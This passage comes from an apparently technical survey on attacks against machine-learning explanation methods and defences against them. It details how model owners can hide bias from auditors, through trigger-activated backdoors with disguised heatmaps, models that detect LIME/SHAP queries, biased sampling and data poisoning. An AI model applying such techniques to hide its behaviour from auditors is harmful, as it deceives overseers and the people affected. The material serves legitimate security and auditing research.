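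The theorem's guarantee is strongest when d is much smaller than D. In the bank example d/D is two thirds, so the theorem guarantees very little even though the trick works. For FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes, the researchers approximated the surface around each image with 30 dimensions, which gives d/D = 0.038. Even this bound is loose for heatmaps with few bright pixels. If a target heatmap has a tenth of its pixels at full strength and the rest at zero, a completely blank heatmap would be within 0.025 of it and so would satisfy the bound. For such targets, the experiments are therefore better evidence than the bound.

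In those experiments, Anders and colleagues could not construct f' exactly, so they fine-tuned existing networks to keep their outputs but produce a target heatmap shaped like the number 42. On test images not used in fine-tuning, the manipulated heatmaps had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to the target. One manipulated network fooled the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients. They report a change in accuracy of about 0.2 percent, but their figures show a larger loss on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where accuracy fell from 92.47% to as low as 91.53%.

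The proposed defence keeps only the part of the gradient that points along the data surface. Two models that agree everywhere on the surface must also agree on this part. Anders and colleagues attacked the projected explanations directly and found them considerably harder to manipulate. But the defence requires an estimate of the surface. For CIFAR-10, this took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and they describe the same task for ImageNet as computationally demanding and challenging.

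### LIME and SHAP share the weakness

SHAP compares outputs instead of measuring slopes, so it is much more stable in the two-feature example. When x₂ moves by 0.0016, its SHAP score changes by 0.01, the same amount as the output.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, generalised this to methods that remove features and watch the prediction. Suppose the model's output changes by at most L per unit of distance. With d features, and with missing values filled in from a fixed baseline or independently of the known features, Shapley scores satisfy

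‖g(f, x) − g(f, x')‖ ≤ 2√d × L × ‖x − x'‖.

Gradient methods need a limit on how fast the model's slope changes, while perturbation methods such as SHAP need only a limit on how fast its output changes. Perturbation methods can still be vulnerable to altered inputs, because an attacker who keeps the full prediction fixed may be able to change the predictions that SHAP collects with some features missing.

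LIME is a perturbation method, but it can also behave like a gradient method. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that a simplified LIME gives the same explanation as SmoothGrad when both use the same Gaussian noise and enough samples. In the two-feature example with σ = 0.001, this version of LIME would also give x₂ a score of 6.1 before the attack and 0 after it. The result applies to continuous features and an unweighted linear fit, whereas standard LIME weights its samples and groups feature values into bins.

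LIME and SHAP have much the same problem as the gradient when the model has been changed. To measure what income contributes, SHAP replaces an applicant's income with someone else's but may keep the original tax figure. The taxes then don't match the income, and the bank can make the model output anything for such applicants. LIME creates similar mismatches when it varies features separately.

The table shows explanations of the bank's score for a man whose scaled income is 0.1 above average, assuming equal numbers of men and women and no link between gender and income.

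| Model and explainer | Gender | Income | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, gradient | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Altered model, gradient | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1,000 |
| Altered model, SHAP with missing values filled in independently | 0.9 | 40.01 | −40 |
| Altered model, SHAP with missing values that fit the known ones | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Altered model, gradient kept to the data surface | 0.9 | 0.086 | 0.034 |

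Gender's score stays at 0.9 throughout, but the alteration makes the other scores so large that gender seems unimportant by comparison. Restricting either explainer to realistic inputs makes gender's importance visible again.

Lin and colleagues prove a general limit on how much two models' explanations can differ. If SHAP fills in missing values independently or from a baseline, the limit depends on the largest gap between the models' outputs anywhere in the input space, and models that agree on every real case can still have a huge gap elsewhere. If SHAP fills in only values that fit the known ones, the limit depends on the gap over real data alone. However, this method gives a weaker guarantee against altered inputs, because a small change to one feature can change which values are plausible for the others. The proof also assumes exact knowledge of these plausible values, which in practice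 have to be estimated.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) exploits this weakness with a tabular model that detects the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate and processes them differently from real data.

### Why attackers favour these two families

Gradient explanations are easier to attack through the input because they can be differentiated with respect to it. Once softplus has replaced ReLU, the software that trains the network can also compute which pixel changes will alter the heatmap. Attacking LIME or SHAP through the input is more cumbersome, since each explanation may require hundreds or thousands of queries. But those queries follow a known procedure, which makes it easier to attack LIME and SHAP by changing the model. This fits the pattern in the surveys, where attacks on image explanations mostly alter the input and attacks on tabular explanations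 mostly alter the model or data.

Both families also return a fixed-length list of numbers, normally one for each feature. An attacker can therefore measure the distance between two explanations as the sum of the squared differences, and minimise it. The attack by Dombrowski and colleagues depends on this calculation, and researchers can use similar measures to report how well an attack worked. A set of rules or a written justification has no equally obvious measure of distance.

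Popularity adds to these technical advantages. Wang and colleagues say they chose their three gradient methods because they are widely available, for instance in the Captum library, and work on many kinds of network. They left out perturbation-based methods because earlier attacks had not focused on them. Each choice is reasonable for a single paper, but when many researchers choose this way, methods that have already been attacked get even more attention.

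### Where the assumptions fail

The curvature argument assumes that an attacker can make arbitrarily small changes to the input. Images, sound and sensor readings allow this, but text does not. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. Someone typing a prompt can change the embeddings only by changing the tokens. If the model is a smooth function of the embeddings, the Hessian bound still applies along the line between two of them, but that line may be long, which makes the bound loose. Inserting or deleting a token also changes the length of the explanation, so the researcher has to decide how to match the old scores to the new ones before comparing them.

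The off-manifold argument, however, is stronger for text. Real token sequences are isolated points in embedding space, so d in the theorem is zero. A smooth function can have any chosen output and gradient at isolated points, so in principle an attacker can change every gradient score without changing any predictions. LIME and SHAP are also vulnerable if they delete words and query the model on fragments that nobody would write.

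In a graph, such as a molecule or a social network, an edge is either present or absent. The smallest change is one edge, so an attacker has to search through combinations of edge changes instead of following a gradient. Many graph explainers return a set of important edges, so the natural measure of change is how much two sets overlap, which does not vary smoothly. Some theory still applies to graphs. Lin and colleagues cite bounds by Chirag Agarwal and colleagues for two graph explainers, GraphLIME and GraphMASK. The off-manifold problem also remains, because removing edges from a molecule can leave a structure that could not exist.

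A reinforcement learning agent learns to choose actions in an environment by trial and error. The argument about curvature applies unchanged to a single decision based on an image. Over a sequence of decisions, a slightly different action leads to a different situation, which affects every later action and explanation, so the attacker has to keep many outputs fixed at once. The agent's behaviour also determines which situations it encounters, and therefore what counts as "real data". A model altered only in situations that the agent never reaches would pass the test of equal behaviour, but one small deviation could take the agent into them.

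The theory fits free-text explanations least well. Subtracting one written explanation from another makes no sense, because two can share no words and mean the same thing, or differ only by "not" and mean the opposite. A model that samples its words at random may also give different explanations of the same answer without any attack. An attacker doesn't need unused directions around the data surface either, because a developer can train the model to write the justification they want. Sarpong and Commey describe even feature attribution for large language models as "largely an open problem", partly because it is unclear whether to score tokens, longer passages or whole documents.

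### From the theorems to real attackers

The curvature bounds hold whatever the attacker knows, which is useful for a defender. But Dombrowski and colleagues showed that explanations can be manipulated by using white-box attacks that adjusted every pixel over hundreds of steps, so their results do not show how well a black-box attack would work.

A company that manipulates its own model does have full access. But the theorem by Anders and colleagues proves only that a suitable model exists. It leaves open whether a network of ordinary size can represent that model, whether training would find it, and whether an auditor would notice. An auditor could easily notice in the bank example, because if an applicant's taxes were 0.01 higher than they should be, the score would fall by 10, enough to turn almost any approval into a rejection. But an auditor limited to real past applications would never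 see this drop.

The bounds are also too loose to certify an explanation against the changes that image experiments usually allow. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If an attacker may change each by up to 8/255, the image can move a Euclidean distance of up to 12.2. For a model with outputs between 0 and 1 and SmoothGrad noise of σ = 0.15, the bound from Wang and colleagues then allows the explanation to change by about 1,080. A smoothed gradient of such a model can never be longer than about 5.3, so the bound rules out no possible change. Lin and colleagues likewise call their own bounds "overly conservative" in many cases, because they rely on the model's worst behaviour anywhere in the input space.

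## Experiments on image classifiers

Most attacks on image explanations follow the design of Ghorbani and colleagues, whose search repeats one update:

x ← clip(x + 0.5 × sign(∇D(x)))

Here D is the change in the explanation, and clipping enforces the pixel limit ε. The sign function keeps only the direction of the slope, so each step raises or lowers every pixel by half a unit of brightness. With ε = 8, a pixel needs at least 16 steps to reach the limit.

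The update does nothing to keep the predicted label from changing, and the algorithm checks the label only when it picks the final image. This works because the pixel changes that alter a deep network's explanation fastest are not necessarily the ones that alter its prediction fastest. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between these two directions of change for 1,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10 and concluded that the directions can be perpendicular.

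The main experiment used 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and SqueezeNet, a compact pretrained network. It tested the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference image and passes the differences back through the network. For all three, the optimised attacks reduced the overlap between the 1,000 pixels ranked most important before and after the change much more than random noise did, though integrated gradients was the most robust.

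Lowering the importance of the top pixels and shifting the heatmap's centre of mass reduced the overlap by about the same amount. But shifting the centre changed the heatmap's appearance more, so two attacks with the same overlap score can produce heatmaps that look quite different. When the attack targeted a chosen region, the network still recognised a trailer truck, but the heatmaps moved to a cloud above it.

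Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility partly to the number of pixels, and CIFAR-10 images, which are much smaller, resisted the attack better. But they used a different network for those images, so size may not be the whole reason. Their algebraic illustration doesn't settle the question either, because it uses a one-layer model in which an attack multiplies every pixel's score by the same factor, which would leave the ranking of the pixels unchanged.

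The same paper attacks influence functions, which explain a prediction by identifying the training examples that affected it most. The network classified images as roses or sunflowers. After a single attack step with ε = 8, on average only two of the five most influential training images were still in the top five. In one case, the network's confidence that a picture showed a sunflower increased, while the most influential training images were now pink and red roses.

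### Changing the network instead of the picture

An attacker who alters pictures has to repeat the work for each one. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, altered the network once and misled its explanations on pictures it had never seen. They fine-tuned pretrained ImageNet networks to minimise

classification loss + λ × fooling loss,

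where λ sets the balance between the two. In one version the fooling loss is the squared difference between the heatmap and a fixed mask that marks only the edge of the picture. Other versions suppress the pixels that originally scored highest, push the centre of mass away, or swap the heatmaps of two classes.

The researchers tested the fine-tuned models on 10,000 validation images. The version that highlights the edge of the image fooled Grad-CAM on 89.2% of images for VGG19, 97.3% for ResNet50 and 81.8% for DenseNet121. It also fooled layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which shares the output score among the units of each layer in turn, on 87.5%, 83.2% and 26.6% of images for the same three networks in that order. The researchers chose the thresholds for success themselves. Swapping the heatmaps of an elephant and a fire engine worked on about 95% of test images for VGG19 when they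 fine-tuned against LRP, but almost never worked on DenseNet121.

Fine-tuning cost the networks some accuracy, with the largest drop in ResNet50, from 76.1% to 73.0%. It might also have changed what the networks relied on, in which case the new heatmaps could be accurate. To check, Heo and colleagues disturbed the image regions in order of importance and tracked how the prediction weakened. In the manipulated DenseNet121, the regions marked by the original heatmap still mattered as much as before, while those marked by the new heatmap mattered less than regions picked at random. The network was therefore still using the same evidence, so the new heatmap was wrong.

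Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, manipulated Grad-CAM's heatmaps without any training. They added one more map to the gradient-weighted sum that Grad-CAM computes, filled it with a large constant, connected it to the next layer with large weights, and subtracted its exact contribution from that layer's bias. The network's output stays the same, but the extra map's value and gradient are so large that it dominates the sum, and every picture gets the same blank heatmap. A variant gives every picture a heatmap in the shape of a smiley.

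Someone who looked at a few of these heatmaps would notice. A subtler version generates a different meaningless heatmap for each picture and adds to the output

0.01 × the fractional part of (10,000 × the sum of the extra map).

This term never exceeds 0.01, but its slope is 100 almost everywhere. It is a deliberate example of the curvature problem. An auditor who inspected the network's structure could find the added parts. Heo and colleagues changed only the weights, so their manipulation is less obvious.

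### Backdoors that wait for a trigger

A manipulated network is harder to catch if it behaves normally until the attacker triggers the manipulation. In their last variant, Viering and colleagues added a small detector for a smiley sticker. The heatmaps highlighted the sticker when it was present and otherwise matched those of the original VGG-16 network. The manipulated network had the same accuracy as the original, 71.6% on clean images and 69.0% on images with stickers. Accuracy was lower with stickers because they covered part of the picture.

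Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, trained backdoors that can control the prediction as well. They fine-tuned a ResNet20 network on CIFAR-10 using both clean images and copies stamped with a white square of 4 × 4 pixels, which covers 1.6% of the picture. The loss combines the usual classification error with the distance between the heatmap and a target, and the choice of target determines the attack:

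- To fool the explanation alone, the attacker keeps the correct label and makes the heatmap show a chosen shape.
- In a "red herring" attack, the label changes to "automobile" and the heatmap points somewhere harmless or shows a meaningless pattern.
- In a "full disguise", the label changes to "automobile" but the heatmap stays as it was before the stamp.

The full disguise changed the label of at least 99.8% of stamped images. Accuracy on clean images stayed within about one percentage point of the original 91.9%. The disguise worked against gradient explanations, Grad-CAM and an LRP-based method, although the gradient heatmaps matched their targets least closely.

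The full disguise also defeats SentiNet, a security tool that relies on explanations. SentiNet cuts out the region that Grad-CAM highlights, pastes it onto clean images, and raises an alarm if their predicted class changes too. This catches an ordinary backdoor because Grad-CAM highlights the trigger. Noppel and colleagues trained a classifier on SentiNet's measurements to distinguish stamped from clean images. Its accuracy was at least 97% for an ordinary backdoor but at most 66.4% for the disguised one, compared with 50% for guessing.

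The method also worked outside images, on an Android malware detector. With ten rarely used web addresses as the trigger, the network classified every malicious app as benign, and the explanations listed common features of benign apps.

### A wrong label with a reassuring heatmap

Backdoors require control over training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, got a similar result by changing only the picture. Their attack, ADV², minimises

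prediction loss + λ × ‖g(f, x') − t‖²

while keeping each pixel within its limit. The prediction loss is small when the network assigns the attacker's chosen class, and t is the heatmap the attacker wants, usually that of the unaltered image. Starting with an ordinary attack on the prediction for a few hundred steps and only then adding the heatmap term made the search much more efficient.

The ADV² attack targets four explainers that work in very different ways: the gradient; class activation mapping, a forerunner of Grad-CAM; RTS, a separate network trained to predict heatmaps; and MASK, which searches for the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction. MASK is the hardest to attack because it runs a new search for each explanation. To attack it, ADV² alternates between improving its estimate of the mask and adjusting the picture, and reruns MASK about every 50 steps to correct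 the estimate.

On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the ADV² attack made the network output the chosen wrong label at least 96% of the time for every combination of explainer and network. The average overlap between the highlighted regions and the originals was above 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match, and above 0.9 for the explainer RTS. The attack also worked on a competition-winning skin lesion classifier, with overlaps above 0.62.

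The attack could even produce a random wrong label together with a heatmap highlighting a random patch. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an explainer captures only part of what drives the prediction, so an attacker can manipulate the explanation and the prediction separately. The evidence is strong for class activation mapping, where the average distance was 0.04 to the target patch and 0.50 to the original heatmap. For the gradient, the distances were 0.10 and 0.16, so the attack had much less control over the heatmap.

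Integrated gradients should in principle offer some protection. Their scores always add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the reference, so a changed prediction has to show up somewhere in the explanation:

Σᵢ |mᵢ' − mᵢ| ≥ f(x') − f(x),

where m and m' are the scores before and after the attack. Zhang and colleagues prove a closely related bound, but point out that it may be too loose to prevent an attack. On a 224 × 224 colour photograph, a probability that rises from 0 to 1 forces an average change of only 0.000007 per input value, which nobody would see in a heatmap.

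### Corrupting the examples of a concept

Concept-based explanations offer a target that heatmaps lack. To measure how much stripes matter to the class "zebra", a method called TCAV takes a few dozen pictures of stripes and some random pictures, and records how one layer of the network responds to each. It then fits a linear boundary between the two groups. The direction v at right angles to this boundary represents "more striped", and the score for a zebra picture is

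S = ∇h · v,

where h is the zebra score as a function of that layer's activations. A positive S means that more stripiness would make the network more confident.

Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, altered the pictures of stripes but not the network or the zebra pictures. They changed each pixel by at most 8/255, over 20 steps, so that the layer responded to the stripes as it would to unrelated pictures. In four layers of InceptionV1, the average score for stripes was between 0.66 and 0.90 before the attack and between 0.17 and 0.44 after it. With random noise instead, it was between 0.61 and 0.67. In the reverse attack, they altered photographs of corgis so that the network's honeycomb class seemed to depend on corgis.

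The attacker doesn't need access to the exact network being audited. Pictures of stripes altered to attack InceptionV1 also lowered the scores in MobileNetV2 and in nearly all the tested blocks of a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Because researchers share and reuse collections of concept pictures, one corrupted collection could mislead many audits.

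### Black-box attacks and vision transformers

Most of these experiments date from 2017 to 2022 and concern convolutional networks. *eXIAA*, from November 2025, describes an attack that also works on a vision transformer, needs only the model's predictions and explanations, and uses no iterative search. Given a picture of a dog, the attack finds the second most likely class, say "cat", and picks the picture that the model classifies as a cat with the highest confidence. It then takes the features with the highest positive scores in the cat picture's explanation and blends them into the dog picture with a small weight α.

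The results depend heavily on the network. This table gives the average change in the DeepLIFT SHAP explanation as a percentage of the original scores, with α = 0.03. DeepLIFT SHAP averages DeepLIFT over several reference images.

| Share of positive features blended in | ResNet-18: attack | ResNet-18: random noise | Vision transformer: attack | Vision transformer: random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
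| 1% | 11.5% | 15.1% | 25.9% | 11.0% |
| 5% | 27.2% | 29.1% | 54.2% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 49.0% | 41.9% | 88.6% | 41.1% |

On ResNet-18, noise damaged the explanations more than the attack did when both altered few features, although *eXIAA* reports that the attack significantly outperforms noise at equal α. On the transformer, the attack did about twice as much damage as noise. This comparison somewhat favors the attack, because the attack also changed the image and the model's confidence more than the noise did. The attack cannot steer a heatmap to a chosen place, so it can disrupt an explanation but would be a poor way to plant a particular false reason.

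Most other recent work on vision transformers has different aims. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) introduces an explainer for them and uses its output to detect images altered to fool the classifier. This method works only if an attack on the prediction also detectably changes the explanation, and ADV² showed that this condition can fail for convolutional networks. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* extends attacks to the heatmaps of CLIP, a model that links images to text.

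### Defences and attackers who know about them

Zhang and colleagues tested ADV² against feature squeezing, a defence that simplifies a picture, for example by smoothing it, and flags it if the prediction changes. Smoothing caught 98.6% of the images made to fool MASK and 99.0% of those made to fool RTS. The researchers then added a term to the attack's loss that kept the prediction stable under smoothing, and detection fell to 16.5% for MASK and 3.4% for RTS. The heatmaps from the adapted attack were about as convincing as before.

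Few defences designed for explanations have faced a comparable test.

| Defence | What its developers tested it against |
|---|---|
| Smoothing the network's units when computing the explanation (Dombrowski and colleagues) | Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed explanation, which did worse |
| Keeping only the gradient along the data surface (Anders and colleagues) | Attacks aimed directly at the projected explanation, which did worse |
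| Comparing several explainers (Noppel and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues) | Nothing yet; both groups only propose it |
| Training an explainer on ADV² images (Zhang and colleagues) | ADV², but not an attack redesigned to beat the training |

Comparing or averaging several explainers is appealing because an attack on one often fails on another. Noppel and colleagues found that their backdoors rarely carried over between methods, and Zhang and colleagues found the same for altered pictures. Both groups also point out that an attacker could optimise against several explainers at once, and some evidence suggests this would work. Anders and colleagues built one network that misled three gradient-based explainers. In the experiments by Heo and colleagues, a ResNet50 fine-tuned against LRP also fooled Grad-CAM on 42.1% of images, although one fine-tuned against Grad-CAM fooled LRP on only 0.8%.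 Combining very different explainers might add more security than combining closely related ones, which would probably add little.

SmoothGrad, which averages over noisy copies of the picture, made model manipulation harder. Heo and colleagues had to give up around 10% of top-five accuracy (how often the right class is among the network's five best guesses) before the SmoothGrad heatmaps of a VGG19 looked convincingly manipulated. But they had fine-tuned the network against the plain gradient, so an attacker who optimised against SmoothGrad might lose less accuracy.

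Training the network for robustness has had mixed results. Standard adversarial training teaches a network to classify altered pictures correctly. Heo and colleagues started with a ResNet50 trained this way, continued the training with their fooling loss added, and still moved its Grad-CAM heatmaps to the edge of the picture. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) combines adversarial training with smoothing inside the network and obtains sparser, more coherent heatmaps. The adversarial training also made the heatmaps more stable under Gaussian noise, which is weaker evidence of robustness than stability under attack.

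Developers also have to decide which attack to train an explainer against, since a heatmap should stay the same only if the prediction does. To defend against attacks that change the prediction, Zhang and colleagues trained the explainer RTS to give altered pictures different heatmaps from the originals. The ADV² attack could then no longer reproduce the original heatmaps. Training an explainer only to keep its heatmaps constant could make that attack easier.

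Certified bounds avoid guessing what the attacker will try. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) treats a heatmap as a labelling of pixels, for example as important or unimportant. It adds Gaussian noise to the picture many times and gives each pixel the label it receives most often. If a pixel gets that label in a share p of the noisy copies, no change to the picture smaller than

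R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the label, where σ is the size of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

But the guarantee covers only small changes. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is a Euclidean distance of 0.32, whereas a limit of 8/255 per value allows a distance of up to 12.2 on a 224 × 224 colour photograph. The guarantee also applies to whatever network it is given, so it does not protect against someone who has already manipulated the weights.

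Backdoors need separate defences. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) focuses on batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's signals using averages stored during training. Noppel and colleagues noticed that their backdoors changed the network's weights more than ordinary backdoors do, which might help a defender who has a clean copy of the network for comparison.

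### The limits of the image evidence

The experiments cover few kinds of picture. All the attacks in this section rely mainly on ImageNet, except the backdoors by Noppel and colleagues, which use CIFAR-10. Photographs in both collections usually show one obvious object, so anyone can see that a heatmap highlighting a cloud is the wrong explanation for the label "truck". A false heatmap might be more convincing on a medical scan, where the right region is less obvious. The experiments with ADV² on skin lesions and the attacks on chest X-rays cover medical images, but they are too few to show how the risk varies between specialities or imaging equipment.

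The attacks are also limited by the access they require. Ghorbani and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues assume full knowledge of the network and the explainer, and attacks that manipulate the model assume control of its weights. These assumptions are realistic for a dishonest developer or a supplier of pretrained networks, but much less so for an outsider who submits a picture to a hospital's system. Brown and Kvinge transferred their attack to unfamiliar networks, but it requires access to the concept pictures. *eXIAA* needs the least access, but on ResNet-18 it barely improves on noise.

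Researchers also use pixel distance to estimate what a person would notice, but the two don't always match. Zhang and colleagues built a version of ADV² that shifts pixels slightly sideways instead of recolouring them. Moving a sharp edge by one pixel can change some values by far more than 8/255 and still be hard to see. The white square in the backdoor experiments is plainly visible, but a viewer might take it for a label or a printing fault. *eXIAA* judges visibility by structural similarity and acknowledges that what counts as visible differs between people.

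## Experiments on tabular models

In most tabular experiments, the attacker is the model's owner, who wants to get a biased model past an auditor. The main constraints on the attacker are which records the auditor sees, who chose those records, and how many queries the auditor can send.

### A model that treats the explainer's queries differently

Slack and colleagues exploited the unrealistic rows that LIME and SHAP generate to build models that discriminate against real people but look harmless when explained. The method has four steps:

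1. Copy real rows and alter the copies as LIME or SHAP would.
2. Train a detector to distinguish the real rows from the altered copies. The researchers used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.
3. Write a biased rule that uses only the sensitive feature, and a harmless rule that uses features unrelated to it.
4. Apply the biased rule to rows that the detector classifies as real, and the harmless rule to all others.

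The experiments tested the attack on three datasets, each with one sensitive feature: COMPAS (6,172 defendants in Florida; race), Communities and Crime (1,994 US communities; the white share of the population) and German Credit (1,000 loan applicants; gender). The table shows how often the attack removed the sensitive feature from first place in the explanation on rows held out for testing. The last column shows how often the model built to fool SHAP made the same prediction as the biased rule.

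| Dataset | LIME, one harmless feature | SHAP, one harmless feature | SHAP, two harmless features | Agreement with biased rule (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | not tested | 80% |

The models built to fool LIME agreed with the biased rule on every held-out row. SHAP was harder to fool because its scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the background average. When no single feature accounts for that difference, SHAP divides it among several, including the sensitive feature.

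The last column weakens the SHAP results. On Communities and Crime, the altered model disagreed with the biased rule on a quarter of real communities, which can only happen when the detector misclassifies a real row as artificial. If the biased and harmless rules agree half the time by chance, the detector misclassified about half the communities. For those communities, the harmless feature determined the prediction, so an explanation that ranks it first is correct.

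The model's owner also has to guess which explainer the auditor will use, because models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and models built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. The biased rules are also extreme. Anyone who compared outcomes by race would notice a rule that labels every African-American defendant high risk, even without an explainer.

### How a Shapley value falls from 1 to 1/3

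A model with three features shows how the trick changes a SHAP score. Let r be race, z an irrelevant feature, and t a feature that always equals r in real data. The original model returns r. The altered model uses the test t = r as its detector, returning r if the test passes and z otherwise. The two models make identical predictions for every real person.

SHAP explains the prediction for the input (r, z, t) = (1, 1, 1) against the background row (0, 0, 0). For each subset of features it evaluates, it sets those features to 1 and the rest to 0. Sarpong and Commey call this the single-reference value function.

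| Features that have joined | Row sent to the model | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| r | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| z | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| t | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| r and z | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| r and t | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| z and t | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| all three | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

In the original model, the output rises from 0 to 1 whenever race (r) joins, so race has a Shapley value of 1. In the altered model, the output rises when the second feature joins, whichever it is. Race joins second in two of the six possible orders, so its value is 1/3. The other two features also get 1/3, so race appears no more important than the irrelevant feature.

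### Defences for LIME and SHAP

One defence is on-manifold sampling, which fills in missing features only with combinations that could occur in real data. In the example, r and t must stay equal. The altered model then returns 1 once either r or t is included, so r and t get 1/2 each and z gets 0. The irrelevant feature z no longer hides the model's use of race, but race still gets only half the credit, so the auditor has to know that t is a stand-in for it.

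Researchers have several ways of generating realistic rows. According to Baniecki and Biecek, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues changed SHAP to draw its replacement values from the neighbourhood of the person whose prediction is being explained, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja used data generators for both LIME and SHAP, and Shrotri and colleagues let the user specify which alterations LIME may make. All three made the attack less effective. The first assumes that there are enough similar real people, the second that the generator has learned how the features depend on each other, and the third that someone knows which combinations are possible. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, add that the user-specified constraints work only on discrete data, and that it is unclear whether the neighbourhood version keeps SHAP's mathematical properties.

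Blesch and colleagues fill in the missing features with knockoffs, synthetic features built so that swapping any feature with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged. Baniecki and Biecek report that this is an effective defence against the attack on German Credit. The method needs a good model of the joint distribution and works poorly when one feature closely duplicates another. In the three-feature example, a knockoff of r must always equal t, and therefore r. Replacing r with its knockoff changes nothing, so race gets a score of 0. Real stand-ins for race are rarely so exact, but the closer they are, the more this defence will understate the influence of race.

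Carmichael and Scheirer leave the explainer unchanged and look for anomalous predictions from the model. The auditor first collects real records and the model's predictions for them. For each artificial row, their algorithm finds the most similar real records and checks whether the model's prediction for the row is consistent with its predictions for those records. It then removes the rows with anomalous predictions before computing the explanation. They report that this method detected the attack and restored the hidden features to LIME and SHAP explanations.

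This defence assumes that the auditor has real records from an independent source and that an honest model treats similar people similarly. An owner who knew about the check might make the harmless rule match the biased one near real data and differ only further away. New defences, such as *SHLIME*, proposed in 2025, still commonly target the 2019 attack.

### Choosing the data the auditor sees

The owner can also leave the model alone and distort the data used to explain it. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit in which the auditor has the model's output for every person in an advantaged and a disadvantaged group, and so already knows the gap in outcomes. The company says that acceptable features account for the gap. To check, the auditor uses SHAP to compare people in the disadvantaged group with background rows from the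 advantaged group. Averaged over both groups, the SHAP scores add up to the gap, so a large score for gender would show that the model uses gender directly.

For privacy reasons, the company sends only a sample of rows from each group. It samples the disadvantaged group fairly but gives each possible background row j a weight ωⱼ, chosen to minimise

|Σⱼ ωⱼ φⱼ| + λW.

Here φⱼ is the score of the sensitive feature when row j is the background, and W measures how far the weighted rows shift the distribution of the model's outputs. A larger λ makes the sample look more natural but hides less. The company tries many values of λ and keeps the weights that hide the most while passing the statistical tests it expects the auditor to run.

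The researchers ran 46 attacks on neural networks, random forests and XGBoost models, using samples of 200 rows. XGBoost is a form of gradient boosting, which adds decision trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. The median attack reduced the sensitive feature's score by about 90% on COMPAS and on a bank marketing dataset, and by about 50% on the Adult census data and Communities and Crime. The auditor's tests consistently failed to detect the fraud.

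The attack works only if the effect of the sensitive feature depends on other features. If a model subtracts a fixed amount from every woman's score, every background row gives gender the same attribution φⱼ, so choosing different rows doesn't change it. The attack also applies only to versions of SHAP that fill in missing features without regard to the known ones.

A more basic weakness is that the auditor lets the company choose the sample. Since the auditor already has a list of all the outputs, they could pick entries at random and request those rows without seeing any more personal data. The company would then have to forge records that produce the listed outputs when the auditor runs them through the model.

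In *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021) changed data values instead of selecting rows. To distort the partial dependence plot for age, they left the age column alone and altered other columns. Their genetic algorithm makes many copies of the dataset, adds noise, swaps columns between copies, and keeps the copies whose plots are closest to the target plot. It needs only the model's predictions, so it works on any type of model.

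On heart disease data, altering two of the 13 columns made the predicted outcome appear to rise or fall with age. The attack also made a model that uses a patient's sex appear to ignore it. The paper describes the change to the data as small because the mean distance between the old and new distributions was under 0.03. If that mean covers all 13 columns, the 11 unchanged ones lower it.

Complex models were generally easier to misrepresent. The researchers measured the squared change in the curve's shape, multiplied by a million. On the heart data, this was 2 for a linear model, 20 for a random forest, 77 for gradient boosting, 501 for a neural network and 798 for a single decision tree. Increasing the number of trees from 10 to 320 raised the figure from 1 to 321 for gradient boosting but lowered it from 62 to 13 for random forests. Even 798 corresponds to a typical shift of about 0.03 in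 the predicted probability, so these untargeted attacks changed the curves only slightly.

The attack assumes that the auditor cannot see the original data. Laberge and colleagues found that their auditor's tests systematically caught an earlier genetic attack on SHAP, partly because that attack ignored correlations between features and could create unrealistic rows. A simple defence could therefore be to compare the supplied data with an independent sample, if the auditor can get one.

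### Reassigning scores between people

Other attacks change which person gets which score. *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (2024) proves that exact Shapley values can fail to reveal this shuffling, although the estimates used in practice reveal some of it. In *The Unseen Hand*, Khan and Khan (2026) make the shuffling subtler by ranking people by score and repeatedly swapping neighbours from different groups with a set probability.

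On diabetes records from 520 patients, the gap in positive predictions between men and women fell from 0.47 to −0.01, and gender's SHAP score fell to about zero. However, another fairness measure, equal odds, moved further from zero, from 0.03 to −0.26. On German Credit, most settings made the gap between the groups slightly larger.

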